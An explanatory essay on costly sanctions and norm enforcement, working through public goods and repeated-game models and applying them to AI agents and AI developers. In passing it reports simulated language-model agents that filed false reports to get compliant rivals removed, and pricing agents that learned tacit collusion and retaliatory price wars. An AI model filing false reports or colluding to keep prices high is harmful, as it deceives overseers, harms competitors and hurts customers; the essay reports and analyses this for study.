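# Costly sanctions and norm enforcement among AI agents and AI developers

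## Norms, sanctions and the problem they address

A costly sanction punishes a party for breaking a shared norm but also imposes a loss on the punisher. Villagers who shun a neighbour for overgrazing the common withhold their help at harvest, but they also lose his. Economists, philosophers and biologists have studied such sanctions for decades, mostly among people, because they are one possible explanation of how groups cooperate when each member gains by shirking. The same problem now arises among AI systems that post, trade and bargain with one another, and among the companies that build them.

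### The parties and the terms

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions over several steps toward a goal, usually on behalf of a person or organisation. *Form Without Function* (2026) describes one example, OpenClaw, which is open-source software that runs continuously on a user's machine, connects to messaging platforms and carries out tasks on its own. Companies also use agents, for instance to write a retailer's advertisements and revise them based on the clicks they receive. The principal is the person or organisation the agent acts for, such as the OpenClaw user or the retailer. A developer is a company or laboratory that builds AI models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. An OpenClaw agent relies on a developer's model to make its decisions. Distinguishing these roles matters because a penalty aimed at one party can fall on another. For example, a fine on the advertising agent comes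 out of the retailer's budget.

A norm is a shared standard of conduct that members of a group expect one another to follow. A habit can be universal without being a norm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) gives the example of a population that brushes its teeth every morning, though nobody's brushing depends on what others do or approve of. Similarly, OpenClaw agents check Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, every 30 minutes because an installed file instructs them to. The rules given to simulated marketing agents in Ye and Steinhardt's *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) are closer to norms. Every agent received the same standards, including a ban on deceptive product claims, and could report the others for a breach. Whether a language model expects anything of its peers, in the philosophical sense, is debatable. Among companies, an understanding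 that each developer lets outside testers examine a new model before release would be a norm.

A sanction is a cost imposed on a party because it broke a norm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) lists correction, open disapproval, gossip, ostracism and physical violence as examples. At the mild end, Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, examined 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments and found that posts containing instructions drew more warning replies ("unsafe", "don't do this") than other posts did. But they sorted posts and replies by keyword and could not see whether a warning changed what any agent did, so these replies may not count as sanctions. At the severe end, the platform in Ye and Steinhardt's work removes the offender, which then earns nothing in any later round. A group of developers could similarly shut a member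 out of their joint research for skipping the outside testing that all of them had promised.

Costly punishment is punishment that also leaves the punisher worse off. In an experiment in *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a language-model agent punishes another agent by giving up one token to take three from it. A developer also punishes at its own expense if it cancels a useful contract with a rival over a broken promise and then pays more elsewhere.

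### A game in which everyone gains by shirking

Economists study the underlying problem with the public goods game, an experiment in which players choose how much to pay into a pool that grows by a fixed factor and then goes out to all of them in equal shares. In a common version four players receive 20 tokens each and the factor is 1.6. Each token in the pool becomes 1.6 tokens, and each of the four players gets a quarter of that, 0.4. If player i contributes c_i tokens, that player's payoff is

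payoff_i = 20 − c_i + 0.4 × (c_1 + c_2 + c_3 + c_4)

If all four players contribute everything, the pool holds 80 tokens and each player earns 0.4 × 80 = 32. If nobody contributes, each keeps 20. If one player contributes nothing while the other three contribute everything, the pool holds 60 tokens and each player receives 24 from it. The three contributors end with 24, and the free rider, who also kept the original 20, ends with 44.

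Perhaps the free rider is simply lucky in having generous companions? The payoffs rule that out:

| Other players who contribute 20 | Payoff from contributing 20 | Payoff from contributing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32 | 44 |
| 2 | 24 | 36 |
| 1 | 16 | 28 |
| 0 | 8 | 20 |

Holding back earns a player 12 more tokens in every row. Players who care only about tokens will therefore hold back whatever the others do, and four such players end up with 20 each instead of the 32 they would have had if all had contributed everything. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026), which runs this game with simulated agents, states that each token contributed costs the contributor a net 0.6 tokens and brings the group 1.6.

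People do not start out this selfish, but many become so. In Fehr and Gächter's (1999) *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, students played ten periods with these payoffs, and by the last period between 53 and 75 percent of them contributed nothing.

AI agents can contribute to a shared pool by leaving some of it unused. Ye and Steinhardt simulated agents fishing on a lake that starts with 3,000 fish and restocks itself in proportion to what remains. An agent that leaves a fish in the water contributes to the pool but gets only part of the benefit. A developer might contribute by paying to test for a flaw that all developers' models share, since every company can use the results.

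The temptation to hold back tokens also grows with group size if the factor stays at 1.6. *The role of peer reward and punishment for public goods problems* includes groups of 16, where a token in the pool returns only 0.1 to each member. A member who holds back 20 tokens there gains 18 rather than 12.

The game leaves out rivalry. A player loses nothing when another earns more, but agents that compete for the same customers do lose, and so do developers. Rivalry probably makes shirking more attractive than the numbers above indicate.

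### Adding a punishment stage

In the game used in *Towards a Biopsychological Understanding of Costly Punishment* (Pfattheicher and Keller, 2014), players see how much each person contributed and may then spend tokens to punish others. Each token spent removes three from its target.

The lone free rider gained 12 tokens by holding back. Four punishment tokens cancel that gain, lowering the payoff from 44 to 32, which is what contributing would have earned. A fifth lowers it to 29, leaving the free rider worse off than if they had contributed. Someone who withholds 10 tokens gains 6, so two punishment tokens cancel the gain and a third turns it into a loss. In general, cancelling the gain takes one punishment token for every five tokens withheld.

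The cost of cancelling a free rider's gain depends on how much each token spent on punishment takes from the target. Weber, Weisel and Gächter (2018), in *Dispositional free riders do not free ride on punishment*, compared punishment that removes three tokens for each token spent with punishment that removes one. Cancelling a gain of 12 tokens costs 4 tokens at the first ratio and 12 at the second. In Fehr and Gächter's experiment, each punishment point took away a tenth of the target's earnings. If three contributors each assign one point to a free rider with 44 tokens, the free rider loses 13.2 tokens and the contributors spend 3 in total.

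Punishment also destroys wealth. The group earns 128 tokens when all contribute and 116 when one player holds back. If the contributors then spend five tokens to remove fifteen from that player, the total falls to 96, and everyone is poorer for that round, including the contributors. The case for the sanction rests on other rounds, in which a player contributes because they expect punishment and nobody has to spend anything. A contributor who leaves the spending to the other two benefits from the same deterrent without spending anything, a problem economists call second-order free riding.

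In laboratory experiments, people punish free riders and contributions do not collapse, contrary to what we would expect if players cared only about money. Such players would have no reason to spend tokens punishing a free rider they will never meet again. Potential free riders can work that out, so they should ignore the threat, and contributions should collapse as before. Yet when Fehr and Gächter kept the same groups of four together and allowed punishment, 82.5 percent of participants contributed their whole endowment in the final period. Pfattheicher and Keller reshuffled their groups every period so that nobody met the same player twice, and about three quarters of their 182 participants, all young men at a German university, still paid to punish at least once.

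The threat of punishment also works on people who are inclined to free-ride. Weber and colleagues first identified participants who would contribute nothing regardless of what the rest of the group did. In a single round without punishment, these free riders gave 1.85 tokens on average, while participants willing to match others gave 7.39. When punishment was available, the free riders gave almost as much as the matchers. Presumably their disposition had not changed, and they gave more because they could now be punished for giving little.

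### How likely and how large a penalty must be

In the laboratory everybody sees every contribution, but outside it breaches go unnoticed, or people notice and do nothing. Becker (1968), in *Crime and punishment*, treated the probability of conviction and the size of the punishment as separate choices for a society. Polinsky and Shavell (2008) still start from these two choices in *Law, public enforcement of*, a survey of the economics of law enforcement.

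Write g for the gain from breaking the norm, F for the penalty, and p for the probability that the group detects the breach and punishes it. In the game, complying earns 32. Breaking the norm earns 44 and carries an expected loss of p × F. Complying is at least as good when 32 ≥ 44 − pF, which is to say when pF ≥ 12. The general deterrence condition is

p × F ≥ g

With g = 12 and certain detection, a penalty of 12 is enough to deter free riding. With p = 0.5, the penalty must be at least 24, or eight punishment tokens. With p = 0.25, it must be at least 48, but the free rider has only 44 tokens to lose. If penalties cannot exceed a player's earnings, no penalty deters free riding once the chance of detection falls below 12/44, about 27 percent.

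Penalties for companies are limited in the same way. If a developer would gain $100 million by skipping a safety test and has a one-in-five chance of being caught, the penalty must reach $500 million to deter it. Few private groups have a way to impose that much. Spending on detection may well deter more than spending the same amount on larger penalties.

The condition assumes a party that weighs only expected gains and losses. A cautious company may comply at a lower penalty. Language-model agents are harder to predict. Ye and Steinhardt warn that the classical assumptions about rational players do not hold for them.

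Mistakes do more damage than the simple formula suggests. Let q be the probability that a player who kept the norm suffers the penalty anyway. Complying now earns 32 − qF, and the condition becomes

(p − q) × F ≥ g

What deters is the difference between the two probabilities. With p fixed at 0.5 the numbers run as follows:

| Chance q that a compliant player is punished | Smallest penalty F that deters | Expected payoff of a compliant player |
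|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 32 |
| 0.1 | 30 | 29 |
| 0.25 | 48 | 20 |
| 0.5 | none | – |

In the third row, one compliant player in four suffers the penalty. The group can still deter free riding if players can go into debt, but compliant players end up with an expected 20 tokens each, the same as if nobody had ever contributed, even before subtracting what the punishers spend. In the last row, compliant players and free riders run the same risk of being punished, so no penalty, however large, makes complying worthwhile, and a larger F only lowers everyone's expected payoff.

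Something close to the last row has happened in simulation. Ye and Steinhardt first tried a rule that immediately removed any agent named in a report. Half the agents in each population were models the researchers had trained on material such as bad medical advice. In two of the three settings, these agents reported others that had broken no norm, and the rule then removed compliant agents nearly as fast as offenders.

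### Losses that are not sanctions

Some researchers use "sanction" for rewards as well, including Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, whose agents may spend a token either to punish or to reward. Rewards and punishments differ in how much they cost the group and when. Suppose that one token buys a reward of three, the same rate as for punishment. Each contributor must then receive 12 tokens to make contributing as attractive as holding back, which costs the group 16 tokens in every round in which all four contribute. The punishers spend five, and only when somebody breaks the norm. The distinction blurs once a reward becomes routine, because withholding it from one party then works like a fine.

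A refusal to deal is a sanction only when it responds to a broken norm. An agent that turns down a trade because the price is too high leaves the other party worse off, as does a developer that declines a partnership because it has no engineers to spare, but neither is sanctioning anyone. Fehr and Gächter cite the British miners' strike of 1984, when mining communities boycotted shops and cinemas and threw strike breakers out of football teams, bands and choirs. The strike breakers had no right to a place in a choir, but their expulsions were sanctions because they would have kept their places if they had stayed on strike.

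That suggests a workable test, which is whether the party would have suffered the same loss if it had kept the norm. In ordinary competition, it would have. When a developer releases a better model at a lower price, its rivals lose customers whether or not they kept their safety promises. In Ye and Steinhardt's chatbot setting, two agents answer the same request and simulated users vote for the better reply. The loser earns nothing that round, even if it behaved scrupulously.

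Applying the test requires knowing a party's motives, which outsiders seldom do. A developer that cuts off a competitor's access to its models may be punishing a breach, trying to remove a rival, or both. Even an injured party is retaliating, not sanctioning, if it hits back at its own discretion, with no prior rule on when or how hard to do so. The false reports in the simulation are hard to classify because the platform meant each removal as a penalty for breaking a norm, while the agent that filed the report used it to get rid of a competitor.

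## How the threat of punishment sustains cooperation in repeated games

Whether a punisher gains more in later rounds than it loses by punishing depends on how much the players care about those rounds and whether they believe the threat. Economists usually study both questions with the prisoner's dilemma, which has only two players and two actions.

Suppose that two developers have promised each other to let outside testers examine every new model before release. To cooperate is to keep the promise, and to defect is to skip the tests and release sooner. Each cell gives A's payoff and then B's, in arbitrary units:

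| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If A and B play only once, A earns more by defecting, whether B cooperates (5 instead of 3) or defects (1 instead of 0). B faces the same payoffs, so both defect and earn 1 each.

The players now repeat the game with no fixed last round. The discount factor δ is the weight, between 0 and 1, that a player gives to the next round's payoff relative to this round's. It can also account for the chance that there is no next round. A perfectly patient player who sees a 10 percent chance that any round is the last has a δ of 0.9. Earning 3 in every round is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ), which is 30 at δ = 0.9.

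### Trigger strategies

A player who follows a trigger strategy cooperates until the other defects and then punishes. In the harshest version, grim trigger, the punishment is to defect in every later round. Anyone who cheats against it earns 5 once and 1 per round from then on. Cooperating is at least as good when

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) and rearranging gives

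δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

At δ = 0.9, a player who defects gives up a stream of payoffs worth 30 for one worth 14. At δ = 0.4, cooperating is worth 5 and defecting about 5.7, so the threat of punishment no longer deters defection. Slow detection, a serious problem between companies, makes cooperation harder to sustain. If a defection goes unnoticed for one extra round, the minimum δ needed for cooperation rises to 0.71.

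The punishment doesn't have to last forever. Suppose that after someone cheats, both players defect for two rounds and then go back to cooperating. The cheat gains 2 now and loses 2 in each of the next two rounds, so the threat deters cheating when 2δ + 2δ² ≥ 2, which means δ must be at least about 0.62.

| Rounds of mutual defection after a breach | Smallest δ that deters |
|---|---|
| 1 | none below 1 |
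| 2 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.54 |
| 5 | 0.51 |
| permanent | 0.50 |

One round of punishment is never enough to deter cheating, because the cheater loses exactly the 2 units it gained, and loses them a round later. Extending the punishment beyond five rounds adds almost nothing to the deterrent.

All of this assumes that nobody knows which round is the last. If both players know that it is round 100, no one can punish a defection in that round, so both defect in it. Nothing that happens in round 99 can then change round 100, so both defect in round 99 as well, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Yet Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, note that people in experiments tend to cooperate in long games with a known end. They also show that, in theory, cooperating can be worthwhile until shortly before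 the end if each player sees even a small chance that the other is the type who would punish at a loss.

### The folk theorem

Punishment can sustain many outcomes besides mutual cooperation. The range depends on each player's minimax payoff, the lowest payoff the others can force on a player who responds as well as possible. In the prisoner's dilemma, B can hurt A most by defecting. A's best reply is to defect too, which gives A a minimax payoff of 1. No threat can push A's average payoff below 1, since A can get at least that much by defecting in every round.

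According to the folk theorem, players can sustain any combination of average payoffs in equilibrium if some pattern of play can produce it, it gives each player more than the minimax payoff, and δ is close enough to 1. In equilibrium, no player gains by being the only one to change strategy. Fudenberg and Maskin proved this for two players even when every threat must be credible.

With three or more players, they need another condition, roughly that the group can raise or lower one player's payoff without changing everyone else's in the same way. In their counterexample, three players always receive identical payoffs. The other two can hold any player's payoff to 0 in a single round, but no credible equilibrium brings the average payoff below 1/4. Punishers in that game suffer whatever the offender suffers, and the group can't reward them for punishing without also rewarding the offender.

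The theorem applies equally to bad arrangements, although it is often cited as good news for cooperation. Suppose that A defects in every second round while B always cooperates. A then averages 4 per round and B averages 1.5. B will keep cooperating if its δ is above roughly 0.84, because the threatened punishment is a payoff of 1 per round forever. The same threat can also enforce a fair norm, and the theorem gives no reason to expect one norm over the other.

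### Threats that players would carry out

A threat deters only if carrying it out would be the punisher's best course at that moment. Grim trigger meets this condition because defecting is the best reply once each player expects the other to defect, so the punisher gives up nothing by doing it. Costly punishment, such as spending tokens to fine a free rider, meets it only if the punisher gains from it later. Game theorists call an equilibrium subgame perfect when every threat in it meets this condition.

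One remedy is to punish anyone who fails to punish, but that threat must be credible too, and so must the threat that backs it. Fudenberg and Maskin describe a game in which the punisher loses 2 in every round of punishing while the offender earns 0, so the penalty for failing to punish must be heavier than the original penalty, the next one heavier still, and so on. Players who discount the future cannot keep increasing the penalties, because penalties far in the future matter very little to them today.

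Players can be deterred from abandoning a punishment if doing so starts it again. In Fudenberg and Maskin's two-player proof, each player holds the other to the minimax payoff for a set number of rounds, and any departure restarts the punishment. Abreu (1988), in *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting*, showed that a group of n players needs only n + 1 plans, one for normal play and one to punish each player. A player's punishment can be the same whatever they did, so there is no need, as Abreu puts it, to "make the punishment fit the crime". Mailath, Nocke and White (2004), in *When the Punishment Must Fit the Crime*, found that this result breaks down in games where players move one after another within a round. Most dealings between AI agents have that form, so a single punishment for each agent may not be enough.

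MIT OpenCourseWare's *Application*, a course chapter on informal cartels, models firms that choose how much to produce, with the price falling as total output rises. With two firms and no production costs, its formulas give relative profits per round of 72 for each firm if both hold output down, 64 for each if they compete normally, and 81 for a firm that alone expands its output. If the punishment is permanent competition, the cartel needs a discount factor δ of at least (81 − 72)/(81 − 64), or about 0.53.

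The alternative is a stick-and-carrot punishment. After a breach, both firms flood the market for one round, which drives the price to zero and leaves them with no profit, and then they return to earning 72 each. Cheating gains a firm 9 but loses it 72 in the next round, so a δ of 0.125 is enough to deter it. One round of zero profit can therefore deter firms that are far too impatient for the threat of permanent competition to work.

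The innocent firm would join in flooding the market because that is the quickest way back to cooperation. If it holds back, the other firm's output still keeps the price at zero, and the flooding starts over, so the return to a profit of 72 comes a round later. Even if flooding caused each firm a loss of L, it would take part as long as L ≤ 72δ/(1 − δ), which at δ = 0.5 allows a loss of 72. *A note on Abreu (1986)* (2005) quotes Abreu's earlier finding that the best two-phase punishment of this kind is the most severe of all punishments that treat firms alike.

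Cooperation is harder to sustain in larger groups. By the chapter's formulas, the threat of permanent competition can sustain a two-firm cartel if δ is at least 0.53, but ten firms need a δ of at least 0.75 and a hundred need 0.96. Each firm's share of the cartel's profit shrinks as the group grows, while the reward for defecting shrinks much less.

### The temptation to forgive

Subgame perfection rules out threats that one player would abandon alone, but it still allows threats that both players would gladly abandon together. Under grim trigger at δ = 0.9, a breach leaves each developer facing a future worth 10 when cooperation would be worth 30. The cheater can propose that they resume cooperating, and the victim gains 20 by accepting. If both developers expect this, the threat does little to deter cheating. In *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, Farrell and Maskin (1989) use this point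 to question the whole approach of sustaining cooperation through such threats, arguing that players who believe cooperation is sustainable are unlikely to abandon it because one of them cheated once.

An equilibrium is weakly renegotiation-proof if it never puts the players in a position that both like less than another position it could put them in. Grim trigger fails this test because both players would rather return to cooperation than defect forever. A punishment can pass if the victim profits from it. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, the cheat can be required to cooperate for a round while the victim defects. With the payoffs above, the cheat earns 0 in that round and the victim earns 5, after which both return to 3. The victim would not agree to skip the punishment, since 5 is more than 3. Cheating gains 2 in one round and loses 3 in the next, so the penalty deters when 3δ ≥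 2, or δ ≥ 0.67. The cheat will also submit to the punishment, because refusing gains only 1 now and delays the return to cooperation by a round.

In Farrell and Maskin's prisoner's dilemma, sufficiently patient players can still sustain everything the folk theorem allows, even when they can renegotiate. Renegotiation is more limiting in other games. Two firms competing on price can share the full cartel profit only if each gets at least almost a third of it, and players in a variant of rock-paper-scissors can't sustain any cooperation. Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019), in *A note on “Renegotiation in repeated games”*, later found a faulty step in one of the proofs and repaired it under slightly stricter conditions. Economists have since proposed several rival definitions of renegotiation-proofness, and *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games* describes the problem as a longstanding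 challenge.

The objection seems especially serious for agents that can easily talk to each other. If carrying out a threat would hurt both sides, either side has a reason to propose dropping it. Designers who want a threat to stay credible would do better to compensate the victim than to rely on the victim's resolve.

### When nobody can see who cheated

So far every defection has been visible. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, study a cartel whose members cannot see each other's output. They see the market price, which falls if a member secretly produces more or if customers happen to buy less. The members can agree to start a price war whenever the price drops too far.

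If the threat works, nobody cheats, and every price war follows weak demand. The firms then punish one another even though they all know nobody broke the agreement. They cannot skip the punishment, because a firm could then cheat and blame weak demand.

The prisoner's dilemma shows what this costs. Let a bad signal appear with probability p = 0.9 if one player defects and q = 0.1 if both cooperate. After a bad signal both players defect for a set number of rounds. Write L for what such a war costs each player in present value. Cheating gains 2 now and raises the chance of a war by p − q, so the threat deters when δ(p − q)L ≥ 2. At δ = 0.9:

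| Length of the war | Cost L to each player | δ(p − q)L | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 round | 1.8 | 1.3 (fails to deter) | – |
| 2 rounds | 3.2 | 2.3 | 2.71 |
| permanent | 10.5 | 7.6 | 2.05 |

With perfect information, the players would have an average payoff of 3. Two-round wars reduce this to 2.71, and about one round in six is a war even though no one ever cheats. Permanent punishment would lose nothing if players never erred, but with errors it wastes nearly half of the gain from cooperation. When signals are unreliable, the best penalty in this example is the shortest one that still deters cheating. Errors do more damage when each side decides for itself how to respond, because one false alarm can then start a feud.

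Cooperation is much easier to sustain when a group has better information about who did what. In *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (1994) show that the folk theorem can still hold when players see only noisy public outcomes. Their main condition is that a breach by one player must affect the distribution of outcomes differently from a breach by any other, so that the group can direct the penalty at the likely culprit. Agents fishing a shared lake could not do this if they saw only that the stock was shrinking, but they could if they had a log of each agent's catch.

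### What changes when the players are AI agents

Two agents that bid in the same advertising auctions may meet thousands of times a day, and a penalty that arrives within seconds is hardly discounted. But an agent that a user starts for one purchase may never meet the seller's agent again. If δ reflects only the chance of another meeting, grim trigger sustains cooperation in the game above only when that chance is at least 50% after every round. A fixed number of exchanges brings back the last-round problem.

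An AI agent's patience also depends partly on its instructions. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) told agents built on Google's Gemini Pro to maximise profit in the current round and ignore the future. The agents settled on the same outcome as players who meet only once. When the agents were not told how many rounds there would be, they wavered between short-term and long-term play. A principal's instructions can therefore set its agent's discount factor, perhaps unintentionally.

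Future penalties also work only if the others can recognise the offender. An agent that can return under a new name after cheating earns 5, leaves its bad record behind and earns 5 again from the next partner. One remedy is to make new names expensive. In the game above, a new name must cost at least 2/δ in the next round, or about 2.2 at δ = 0.9, to cancel the gain from cheating. But honest newcomers must pay this too, and their principals may stay away as a result.

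Two copies of one model might cooperate without any threat of punishment if they receive the same instructions, reliably choose alike, and understand that they do. They can then only both cooperate, for 3 each, or both defect, for 1 each. Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is a sound basis for cooperating, since one copy's choice does not cause the other's. In practice, copies work for different principals under different instructions, so their resemblance is partial at best. The resemblance may also weaken enforcement, because a flawed argument that persuades one copy to defect is likely to persuade the copies that should punish it.

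Software can also make commitments that people cannot. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced program equilibrium, in which each player submits a program that can read the other's code before choosing. One such program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, each earns 3 in a single round, and a player who switches to any other program earns at most 1. The punishment is credible because the program cannot be changed once submitted, which also rules out renegotiating the punishment. But one extra space in either program's code would make both defect, even if the programs were otherwise identical. A language model's behaviour comes from billions of numerical weights that no one can yet read to tell how the model will act, and developers of proprietary models keep them secret. Showing another party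 the agent's prompt is easier, but that party then needs proof that the agent is actually using it.

### Clifton's switching rules

Jesse Clifton, who studies conflict between AI systems, has sketched how designers might build the theory into learning agents. Two parties first agree on a welfare function, a formula that scores joint outcomes. They then compute the pair of policies (rules that map what an agent observes to what it does) that maximises this score. Each agent follows its cooperative policy until a switching rule detects a defection from everything the agent has observed, then changes to a punishment policy.

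The switching rule is the most important part of the strategy, and Clifton lists several versions. An agent might switch whenever the other agent's action differs from the agreed policy, which requires seeing the action. It might switch when its own average reward falls a set margin κ below what cooperation should yield. Or it might train a model to estimate the probability that the other agent is cooperating, and switch when the estimate drops too low.

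The version based on rewards has the difficulty that Green and Porter described. Suppose cooperation yields an average of 3 per round, and each round's reward varies by luck with a standard deviation of 2. The average over 100 rounds then has a standard deviation of 0.2. With κ = 0.4, the agent wrongly switches about one time in forty. But a partner that defects in one round out of twenty lowers the average by only 0.15, and the agent catches it roughly one time in ten. With a smaller κ, the agent would catch more cheats but also punish more innocent partners.

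The most extreme punishment policy is to minimise the other agent's payoff forever. Clifton considers this dangerous and notes that grim trigger has done poorly in empirical comparisons of strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. He suggests training more forgiving policies. The learning methods he builds on assume two agents that know each other's goals, and he leaves larger groups and private information as open questions. The two sides must also agree on the welfare function, which may be harder than enforcing it when their bargaining power is unequal.

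### Punishment in pricing experiments

Clifton's agents would be designed to punish, but *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano et al., 2020) showed that programs can also learn to punish on their own. The study simulated competing firms whose prices were set by simple programs using Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of what each action earns in each situation. The programs could not communicate and were not instructed to collude, yet they settled on prices above the competitive level. When the researchers forced one program to undercut its rival, the rival cut its price too, and both then gradually raised their prices back. This is a finite punishment followed by a return to cooperation, much as the theory describes, although the norm it enforced was keeping prices high, which would harm every customer.

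Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, found that pricing agents built on language models, which need no long training in the market they enter, also reached prices above the competitive level. This was partly because the agents avoided price cuts that might start a price war. But the evidence is mixed. Yao and colleagues cite other work in which popular models behaved so inconsistently that their choices resembled random moves.

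Yao and colleagues' experiment comes closest to testing the threat of punishment. Two agents repeatedly chose how much to produce. Each would produce 5 units if they played only once and 3.75 if they maximised joint profit. Both began at 5, then one cut its output to 4, the other followed, and by the fifth round both were at 3.75. In round 6 the researchers made one agent defect by producing 5.625, and the other responded by producing 5. They then made the defector drop to 2.5, well below its cooperative share, and the other agent returned to 3.75.

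The second half of this episode resembles Farrell and Maskin's penance. When the agent produces 3.75 and the other player produces 2.5, the agent earns 32.8 under the experiment's profit formula, compared with 28.1 when both cooperate, so the injured party gains from the apology. Yao and colleagues interpret the agent's output of 5 as deliberate punishment, motivated by a dislike of unequal outcomes. But the agent would also have produced 5 in a single meeting, so it may simply have gone back to competing. Its most profitable reply to the other player's 5.625 would have been about 4.7, so if choosing 5 was costly punishment, it cost the agent less than half a percent of its profit.

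Cooperation also faded towards the end. While the other firm still produced 3.75, an agent raised its output to 4.5 in the ninth of ten rounds and played its selfish best reply in the tenth. In theory, fully rational players reason backward from the last round and play selfishly from the start, so the agents behaved more like human players.

It is unclear how much of this behaviour came from the models rather than their prompts. The sample prompt in Yao and colleagues' paper, written for a related game about sharing network capacity, includes an explanation of the benefits of cooperating and an instruction to punish an opponent who exploits the agent. With a plainer prompt, agents in both games changed their behaviour only slowly, and their eventual behaviour depended on their first moves. In larger groups, agents cooperated when they could see each other's choices but behaved erratically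 when they saw only the total, even though the total was all they needed to calculate their own profits.

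## Who bears the cost of punishing

When two developers have a pact and one breaks it, only the other can punish the breach. In a larger group, several members could punish it, but each would rather leave that burden to someone else, a problem called second-order free riding.

Call the lone free rider in the four-player game A, who has 44 tokens, and the contributors B, C and D, who have 24 each. Five punishment tokens make free riding a loss for A. Suppose that this persuades A to contribute in the next round, when everyone then earns 32, and that A would otherwise hold back again. B's earnings over the two rounds depend on who pays:

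| Who pays the five tokens | B's earnings over two rounds |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 48 |
| B alone | 51 |
| B, C and D in equal shares | 54.3 |
| C and D | 56 |

B gains from enforcement even if it bears the whole burden, but it gains most if C and D bear it instead. C and D are in the same position, so each of the three may wait for the others to act.

In larger groups, a lone punisher may not break even. With 16 players and the same factor of 1.6, one free rider costs each of the 15 contributors 2 tokens per round, and it takes seven punishment tokens to make free riding a loss. If the free rider then starts contributing, a punisher who paid all seven gets back 2 tokens in each later round, while the contributors as a group recover 30 in the first.

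The problem also appears in evolutionary models, where players copy others who earn more. *Context-sensitive norm enforcement reduces sanctioning costs in spatial public goods games* (Lee, Cleveland and Szolnoki, 2025) uses a model in which a punisher earns what an ordinary cooperator in the same group earns, minus a fixed cost for every defector present. Punishers therefore earn less than other cooperators whenever their group contains a defector, and the same otherwise. If everyone interacts with everyone, cooperators who never punish gradually replace the punishers, and then defectors can return.

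### What people do in the laboratory

Many people still pay to punish others. Among the 112 students in Fehr and Gächter's first experiment, average contributions in groups that changed every period were 3.7 tokens without punishment and 11.5 with it. In groups that stayed together, they were 7.5 and 17.0. Contributions jumped as soon as the researchers introduced punishment and dropped as soon as they withdrew it. In the stable groups, players who gave at least 14 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 punishment points, enough to remove about two thirds of their earnings.

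The same two economists published a stricter test in 2002. They used 240 students and the one-for-three ratio, and they arranged the groups so that no two people met twice. If a free rider reformed after being punished, only strangers benefited. Still, 84 percent of the participants punished at least once in six periods. Fehr and Gächter attributed this to anger at free riders, which would explain why people punish without calculating who else might pay to do it.

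Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach (2006) had 84 participants, in groups of 12, choose in each of 30 rounds whether to join a community with sanctions or one without. In the first round, 37 percent chose sanctions, and they earned less than the others (39.2 tokens against 44.3). By the last round, 93 percent chose sanctions, and they earned more than the others (51.4 against 41.9). Members of the community with sanctions could also reward each other, so punishment may not explain the whole result.

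In 2023 Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues, in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, repeated the experiment with 1,008 participants in seven European laboratories. In five of the laboratories, the result met every criterion they had set in advance. In Oxford only 64 percent had chosen sanctions by the end, and in both Oxford and Warsaw the difference in earnings was too small to rule out chance. Depending on the laboratory, between 16 and 30 percent of high contributors punished low ones. Most of the people who benefited from the sanctions were therefore second-order free riders, but the system still worked. Fehr and Gächter cite a model in which a minority of fair-minded players is likewise enough to enforce full cooperation.

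The minority who punish may lose heavily by doing so. Anna Dreber and colleagues (2008) had 104 people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in pairs, with a third option of paying 1 unit to take 4 from the other player. The option raised cooperation from 21 to 52 percent of decisions in one version and from 43 to 60 percent in another. But average earnings did not rise, and the participants who punished most tended to earn least. Punishing seldom restored cooperation and sometimes led to a round of mutual punishment.

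This correlation doesn't prove that punishing lowered anyone's earnings. Players who met more defectors had more occasion to punish and would have earned less anyway. Because they played in pairs, they also had a cheaper way to respond to a defector, which was to stop cooperating. In a group of four, that would hurt the other contributors too. Simon Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton, also in 2008, found that punishment lowered groups' net earnings over ten rounds but raised them over fifty.

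### Punishing the contributors

Most early experiments took place in a few rich Western countries. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran the four-player game with the one-for-three ratio in 16 cities, with 1,120 undergraduates of similar age and background. They looked for antisocial punishment, defined as punishing someone who gave as much as the punisher or more. There was hardly any in some cities, but in others participants punished these people as harshly as they punished free riders.

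With punishment, average contributions ranged across cities from 29 to 90 percent of the endowment, and they were lower where antisocial punishment was more common. Punishing people for giving little also had less effect in those cities, and in some of them punishment did not increase cooperation.

Revenge explains part of this antisocial punishment. Participants who lost tokens to punishment in one period punished contributors more in the next. They never learned who had punished them, so they presumably targeted the people they most suspected. But the link was strong in only seven of the 16 cities. Antisocial punishment was also more common in countries with a weak rule of law and weak norms of civic cooperation, although 16 groups of students are a small sample for comparing countries.

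*Who punishes*, a later analysis of the same data, found that contributing more did not lead to more punishment in any city. In most cities it led to less, and in Riyadh and Muscat there was no significant relationship. This is compatible with the original finding because the original study counts punishment as antisocial when someone who gives 2 tokens punishes someone who gave 5, even if everyone else gave 15. In the worst cases, punishment apparently no longer depended on what people contributed. Free riders and contributors then run similar risks of being punished, so even a heavy penalty does not deter free riding.

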